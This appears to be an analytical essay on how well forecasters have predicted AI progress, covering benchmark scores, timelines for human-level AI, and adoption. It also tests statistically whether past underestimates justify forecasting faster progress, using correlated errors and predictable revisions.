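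Confusing the two kinds of forecast also makes revisions look larger than they are. In early 2026, several newspapers reported that the forecast had been delayed, but they were comparing the old most likely year with a new median or a new model's output. The medians did move later during 2025, to about the end of 2030 for Kokotajlo and to 2035 for Lifland. Both have since moved much earlier, and in November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

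### Hydrogen, carbon capture and public concern

The forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute compares their median forecasts for 2024 with the outcomes:

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
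| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters were closer on both, but the experts were closer on AI. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only where progress was slow, so neither result shows that the more accurate group understood the subject better.

The carbon capture forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. New plants take years to finance and build, so a forecaster could have checked in 2022 which were likely to be running two years later. A benchmark score can jump in a day when a company releases a model, so a forecaster has much less to check in advance.

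People who follow AI closely also overestimated how much others would think about it. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The figure had been about 0.4%, so the forecast implied roughly a fivefold rise in a year. The actual figure rose to about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a small round number. A few gave figures above 5% because they expected job losses and safety fears to make concern surge.

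The survey question may also be a poor measure of concern. Someone can worry a lot about AI and still name the cost of living as the country's biggest problem. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who made the same mistake in *AI 2027*, wrote in their August 2026 update with Halstead that AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier, even though the survey figure hadn't changed.

### Whether slow adoption explains the errors

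One explanation for forecasts like Hinton's is that people judge a technology correctly but forget how long it takes to spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. They argued that such technologies take decades to change an economy because organisations have to change how they work, and that this is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous.

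Kapoor and colleagues, including Rishi Bommasani, developed the argument in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The paper describes two opposing camps. Technological determinists, who include many AI company leaders, expect superintelligence to overcome obstacles such as regulation and organisational habits. Defenders of the status quo want to make AI fit existing institutions. Kapoor and colleagues think that AI will transform society and that the obstacles are real, so they want to study which ones people can remove. If clinical trials are holding up new drugs, for example, they would ask whether regulators could make trials faster.

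They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. METR's finding that models design poor tests of AI is consistent with this. The gap is a limit on what AI can do, so some of what looks like slow adoption may be AI's weakness at work that benchmarks don't measure.

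The explanation fits only some of the overestimates. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do. The driverless-car forecasts also failed mainly because the technology wasn't ready, rather than because of regulators or reluctant customers. In 2021 no company had a car that could replace human drivers across the country. Amodei's coding forecast fits better, because programmers at Anthropic came close to what he predicted well before the rest of the industry.

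Revenue is the strongest evidence against the explanation that forecasters generally forgot how slow adoption is. If they had, their revenue forecasts should have been too high, but in 2025 AI companies earned about twice what the AI Digest respondents expected. Workers also used AI more than the expert panel had predicted.

Epoch AI's review of the survey quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict but more useful at the rate sceptics predict. The reviewer mostly agrees, but notes that, judging by revenue, AI seems to be becoming useful faster than either group expected.

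Kapoor and colleagues could reasonably reply that adoption can lag behind capability and still be faster than forecasters expected. Anthropic's annualised revenue of around $65 billion in September 2026 was less than 0.1% of world output, and buying a coding tool requires far less change than reorganising a hospital. But if adoption can lag and still exceed forecasts, the lag alone is no reason to lower a forecast of how much people will use AI or pay for it. The forecaster also needs to estimate how long the lag will be in the relevant field.

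### Which errors a simple rule would have prevented

A no-change forecast would have worked best for carbon capture and public concern. The International Energy Agency put carbon capture from the air at about 0.01 million tonnes a year in 2022, the same as the outcome for 2024. For public concern, a no-change forecast would have been off by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the median respondent.

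A base rate would have helped with forecasts about radiologists' jobs. The economist James Bessen looked at about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census and found that automation had eliminated only one by 2010, elevator operator. That record is a strong reason to expect hospitals to keep hiring radiologists, though it can't be used to predict how well software will read scans.

A forecaster in 1965 would have needed evidence from other ambitious projects to see that Simon was probably wrong. At the start of that year, the field of AI had gone nine years without producing human-level AI. Laplace's rule would have given it a 67% chance of succeeding in the next 20 years, which would have supported Simon's forecast. Starting instead from a first-year chance of between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50, Davidson's range for ambitious technologies, gives a 20-year chance of 6% to 26%.

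METR's trend, published in March 2025, was a good check on Musk's forecast, but it underestimated progress. Extended to the end of that year, it implied that AI would be able to complete, half the time, tasks that take people just under three hours. The actual figure was about five hours, and AI was still far from being smarter than any human.

Extrapolating a short trend would have made forecasts for driverless cars too optimistic. Waymo reported to California's motor vehicle department that human drivers had to take over about 0.8 times per thousand miles in 2015 and 0.2 times in 2016. If that fourfold yearly improvement had continued, takeovers would have fallen to about one every 500,000 miles by early 2020, which is roughly how often human drivers have a crash that police record. But by 2018 the rate had fallen only to about 0.09 per thousand miles. Two years of data were weak evidence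 of how fast the rate would keep falling. Takeovers are also a crude measure of safety, since most don't prevent a crash.

Trend extrapolation would also have worsened the SWE-bench forecast in *AI 2027*, which was 85% for the middle of 2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. The best score had risen from 33% in August 2024 to 72% in December, and extending that rise in log-odds to the same date gives more than 95%. A forecast that the score would stay at 72% would have missed by less than three points, but it would have done much worse over a longer period, because the best score passed 90% in April 2026.

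## Whether past misses justify forecasting faster progress

Eli Lifland badly underestimated the MATH and MMLU scores in Steinhardt's contest, and in 2022 he reviewed his record in *personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*. A reader commented that since all these forecasts had been wrong in the same direction, human-level AI would probably also come sooner than expected. Lifland answered that a few results shouldn't change anyone's mind that much, and that an earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions had found weak signs of forecasters overestimating progress.

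The reader's argument now has many more misses behind it. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Forecasts of AI capability have come out too slow.
2. They did so because forecasters have a lasting bias, not because of bad luck.
3. Today's forecasts still contain that bias.
4. So forecasters should move today's forecasts earlier, including their dates for human-level AI.

### How general the misses are

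Forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly too low in 2022 and again in the expert panel's surveys, but AI Digest's respondents made errors in both directions in 2025. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also found errors in both directions in the 2016 survey, where AI researchers had dated six milestones too early and six too late, usually by a small margin.

A much larger study, published in the journal PNAS in October 2026, measured bias in forecasts on twelve subjects. Michael Gilead's group at Tel Aviv University collected 1,014,122 forecasts spanning ten years from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold), where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. According to the abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. An earlier version of the paper,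 *The knowability of the future*, reports that the forecasts were well calibrated early on, when there was little information.

The Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, in *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), reports that forecasters' probabilities were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for those involving elections. The error for technology is the opposite of the bias in the reader's argument.

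It isn't a direct contradiction, though. A technology question on these sites may be about a product launch or a company announcement, and a bias on those questions may not apply to forecasts of test scores. A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how large a miss was. A market on whether the best score will pass 20% resolves the same way at 21% and at 50%. And the news report gives only the direction of the bias, not its size, which could be very small.

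Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, adds the usual objection that forecasts can be well calibrated and still tell nobody anything.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) examined 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and also found biases that differ by subject. On Kalshi, the biases also depended on the time left before the outcome. So a bias measured on one kind of question over one length of time is poor evidence about another kind. This weakens any argument from test scores to human-level AI, but it also means the PNAS result can't show that benchmark forecasts are free of bias.

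### Ten misses or one

Forecasts of AI progress tend to err in the same direction. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate with scores on the three other benchmarks in AI Digest's survey, perhaps because all five reflect one underlying capability. If that capability improves faster than expected, all five forecasts will be too low, and counting them as five independent misses would overstate the evidence for forecasting faster progress.

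Statisticians have a formula for this. Suppose n errors each have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m independent errors would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent errors that would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten misses with a pairwise correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent misses. Asking more equally correlated questions hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent misses can never exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25.

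To see how much this matters, take someone who starts out undecided between two possibilities. Either forecasters are unbiased, and half of all results beat the median forecast, or they have a lasting bias, and 80% do. Each independent result above the median multiplies the odds of bias by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. Using the effective sample size as the number of results (a rough shortcut), ten results that all beat the forecast lead to these conclusions:

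| Correlation between errors | Effective number of misses | Probability of a lasting bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 64% |

Ten misses can be anything from very weak evidence to near-proof, depending on how correlated they are. The true correlation is unknown, but it is probably high, towards the bottom of the table, for benchmarks that all depend on better language models. Asking more people doesn't solve the problem, because their errors on the same benchmark have the same cause.

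The best answer to this objection is that the misses come from different years. Minerva raised the MATH score in 2022 but contributed little to the jump in FrontierMath scores in 2026. Suppose twelve misses came in three waves of four, with a correlation of 0.8 within each wave and none between waves. Each wave would then count as about 1.2 independent misses, for a total of 3.5, and the probability of bias would be 84%.

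The count also has to include waves in which forecasters did well, such as 2025 for AI Digest's respondents. Adding a fourth wave of four results, split evenly above and below the forecasts, lowers the probability to 80%. This is still fairly strong support for a bias, but it assumes that the waves are independent. If forecasters underestimated each new wave because they kept relying on the same outdated growth rate, the waves are related too, but that shared cause is itself a lasting bias.

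This calculation uses only the direction of each miss, but the size also matters. The first MATH result was about four times the median forecast and far outside the 90% interval. A single miss that large is good evidence that the forecasters' ranges were too narrow, but only weak evidence that forecasters consistently underestimate progress.

### Which misses people notice

The choice of questions can create an apparent bias. Organisers like to ask about benchmarks that are new and unsolved, and whose scores are likely to change. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The same people would have looked consistently too cautious if the organisers had asked only about benchmarks, and too bold if they had left benchmarks out.

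Timing has a similar effect because only forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong before their target date. For example, an unbiased forecaster might make ten forecasts for 2030, of which five will turn out too low and five too high. By the end of 2026, the best scores may already have passed two of the low forecasts, but none of the high ones can fail before 2030. The record would then contain two misses, both of which underestimated progress. Several of the panel's best-known misses, including its FrontierMath forecast for 2030, come from a similarly incomplete record.

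It is harder to assess how publicity affects which misses are well known. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. An expert whose forecast had been about right would have made a less interesting headline. But the forecasts of Simon, Hinton and Musk are famous for being too fast, and earlier in 2026 newspapers reported the supposed delay to *AI 2027*. People who think a milestone is impossible may also never publish a date for it, which would make the published dates too early on average.

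It isn't clear which way this biases the public record. Scoring every question in a tournament, including the boring ones, and treating a list of striking misses only as examples avoids the problem.

### Predictable revisions

Even if past forecasts were biased, current ones may not be, because forecasters read about their misses and many have changed their predicted dates substantially. If they have changed them enough to be well calibrated, probability theory implies that they cannot predict whether their next revision will be earlier or later.

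Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that AI will pass some test by 2028, and new results are due next month. Good results would raise the forecast to 60%, and bad results would lower it to 20%. If both are equally likely, the average future forecast is 40%, the same as today's. If the forecaster thinks good results are three times as likely as bad ones, the average is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%, so they should already be saying 50%. Anyone who expects to raise their forecast on average has evidence that they haven't used yet.

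Only the average revision has to be zero. The more likely direction can be known in advance if upward and downward revisions differ in size. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of a breakthrough this year will probably lower that figure a little after each month without one, and will raise it to 100% if the breakthrough comes.

Forecast dates can move later even when the forecaster has made no mistake and learned nothing new. If human-level AI has a steady 5% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date is always about 13.5 years away, so each year without it moves the date a year later. Revisions towards later dates can therefore be routine, whereas a long run of revisions towards earlier dates needs an explanation.

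One explanation is chance. If moves in each direction are equally likely, five in a row will go the same way one time in 16. A longer run, or a run of large moves, would suggest that the forecaster is underreacting, changing the forecast by only part of what each new result justifies. The published sequences don't show a clean run:

| Forecast | Even-odds years, from first to latest |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys, every task | 2061, 2060, 2047 |
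| AI Impacts surveys, every occupation | 2138, 2164, 2116 |
| Ajeya Cotra, human-level AI | 2050s (in 2020), 2040 (in 2022) |
| Eli Lifland, human-level or similarly powerful AI | about 2060, about 2050 (in 2022), 2031 (early 2025), 2035 (late 2025), then earlier again |

The Cotra dates are from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. It concludes that most of the assumptions critics attacked held up well but that the headline date was about twenty years too late. The verdict on the date is premature, since human-level AI hasn't arrived, but the retrospective does show that getting the parts of a forecast right doesn't guarantee that the date will be right.

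Lifland's dates have moved in both directions, but the net change since 2022 is very large. This counts against his forecasting less than its size suggests, because his early forecast covered a wide range of dates. When his median was about 2060, he also gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. If it arrives by then, a good forecaster should expect a surprise of roughly that size one time in ten.

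Lifland's revised forecast for when AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad looks more like underreaction. After the MATH result in 2022, he moved his median from 2047 to 2033, but AI reached that level in 2025. His 14-year correction still left the forecast eight years too late. He had even written that he should trust his own scepticism somewhat less.

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, began its first timelines update of 2026 by reminding readers that it had promised to update "in both directions". This update moved its dates earlier. For AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo had also lowered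 the 80% time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The AI Futures Project's next update moved the dates slightly earlier again, and its November update moved them much earlier. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so the pattern alone is weak evidence. It is more telling that Kokotajlo cut one of the model's requirements by two-thirds after seeing a single system. That kind of change is a judgment that nobody can check against a trend.

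Whether a bias remains also depends on the forecaster. In early 2026, Manifold's traders already expected METR's time horizon to double about every four months, while the expert panel's median matched the old seven-month rate. Moving both forecasts earlier by the same amount would have improved the panel's but might well have made the traders' worse.

### From test scores to dates

Even if forecasters still underestimate next year's benchmark scores, that doesn't show that their dates for human-level AI are too late. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, people who expected machines to do every task better than humans by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected this later.

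Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about how fast benchmark scores will rise and disagree about what the scores mean. It contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has publicly argued that human-level AI is several decades away. Someone with Erdil's view can accept that scores will soon approach the maximum, because they regard benchmarks as a weak guide to the date when AI could take over most work. A surprisingly high score would give them a reason to change their forecast for the next score, but not their forecast for that date.

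RE-Bench was designed to track progress towards automating AI research, but its tasks are well defined, give quick feedback and seldom require doing several things at once. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many experiments running in parallel, so a system could master the benchmark and still be unable to run a research project.

The view's weakness is that it can become impossible to test. If no benchmark score would lead its supporters to forecast an earlier date, they need to name other evidence that would. AI companies' revenue is a natural candidate because customers pay for work that is useful to them, and forecasters underestimated revenue too. But the leading companies' revenue is still a tiny share of the world economy, so it is better evidence that current AI is useful than that broad automation is near.

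People who think benchmark scores matter have trouble saying how much. In his 2022 review, Lifland called himself "generally confused" about how to revise a forecast date after a result like the one on MATH. He adjusted by intuition, based on how surprised he was, and suspected that very few people had a better method.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered a more direct test of whether short-run accuracy shows whose long-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved, then compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-run beliefs were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

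This result is a reason not to treat the winners of one-year contests as authorities on the distant future, but it is a weak test of the argument about AI because the long-run questions were about catastrophes, not about when human-level AI would arrive. The institute also measured accuracy across a mixture of subjects, including hydrogen and nuclear weapons. A study restricted to AI questions could show a connection that this one did not.

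Evidence from other fields is thin. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, studied precise forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, though not on everything they were asked. So expertise can help over decades, at least on a subject where, unlike in AI, change is rare.

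In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) writes that AI systems equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to find out how quickly this skill declines on other kinds. AI systems, like superforecasters, may therefore be less reliable when they forecast the arrival of human-level AI.

### A growth rate as a base rate

A better argument for expecting fast progress than the list of past misses is that cautious forecasters picked the wrong base rate. For METR's time horizon, the most relevant past cases are earlier years of the same series, and even at the old seven-month doubling time, the horizon more than tripled each year. By this reasoning, a forecaster who expects growth of only a third next year would be departing from what is known, as with Moore's law under the Golden Rule.

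Lifland similarly thought he had ignored the base rate for fast progress on new language benchmarks. He gave the example of SuperGLUE, on which AI passed the human score about a year and a half after the benchmark's release.

Trend extrapolation has had some striking successes. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) recalls that people who extrapolate trends had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. By July 2026, AI had probably matched them. This is only one case, and Good Judgment disputes the comparison, but the extrapolators' date will probably prove closer than the expert panel's median of 2030.

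If this argument is right, using the measured growth rate already corrects for past misses, and no further correction is needed. For example, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026. Doubling that to allow for past caution gives 48 hours, which is also what a four-month doubling time implied when Cotra made the forecast. Doubling a forecast already based on the four-month rate would give 96 hours, far above what even METR's 3.6-month rate implied. The past misses came largely from people who hadn't followed the recent trend, so those misses aren't evidence that forecasts based on the trend were also too low.

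Sceptics can reasonably reply that a growth rate is a base rate only for the series it came from. No series measures the distance to human-level AI, so forecasters still have to decide what time horizon or Capabilities Index score would count as reaching it. They have wide latitude in that decision. Kokotajlo lowered his required time horizon from three years to one, which, at a four-month doubling time, brings the forecast date forward by about six months with no change in the trend.

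Without such a series, a forecaster has to rely on looser comparisons. The reader who told Lifland to expect faster progress had made a rough list of how long earlier grand technical challenges took to solve. The median was about 35 years, which in 2022 meant 2057. Lifland's own median was already 2050. The reader would have moved the date earlier because machine learning was advancing quickly, but the base rate by itself supported a later date than Lifland's.

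Questions from the 2022 tournament that resolve in 2030 will better test whether accuracy on near-term questions carries over to eight-year forecasts. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, superforecasters will get a logarithmic score of −4.61 and experts −2.41, a large advantage for the experts. If he doesn't, the scores will be nearly equal, at −0.01 and −0.09.
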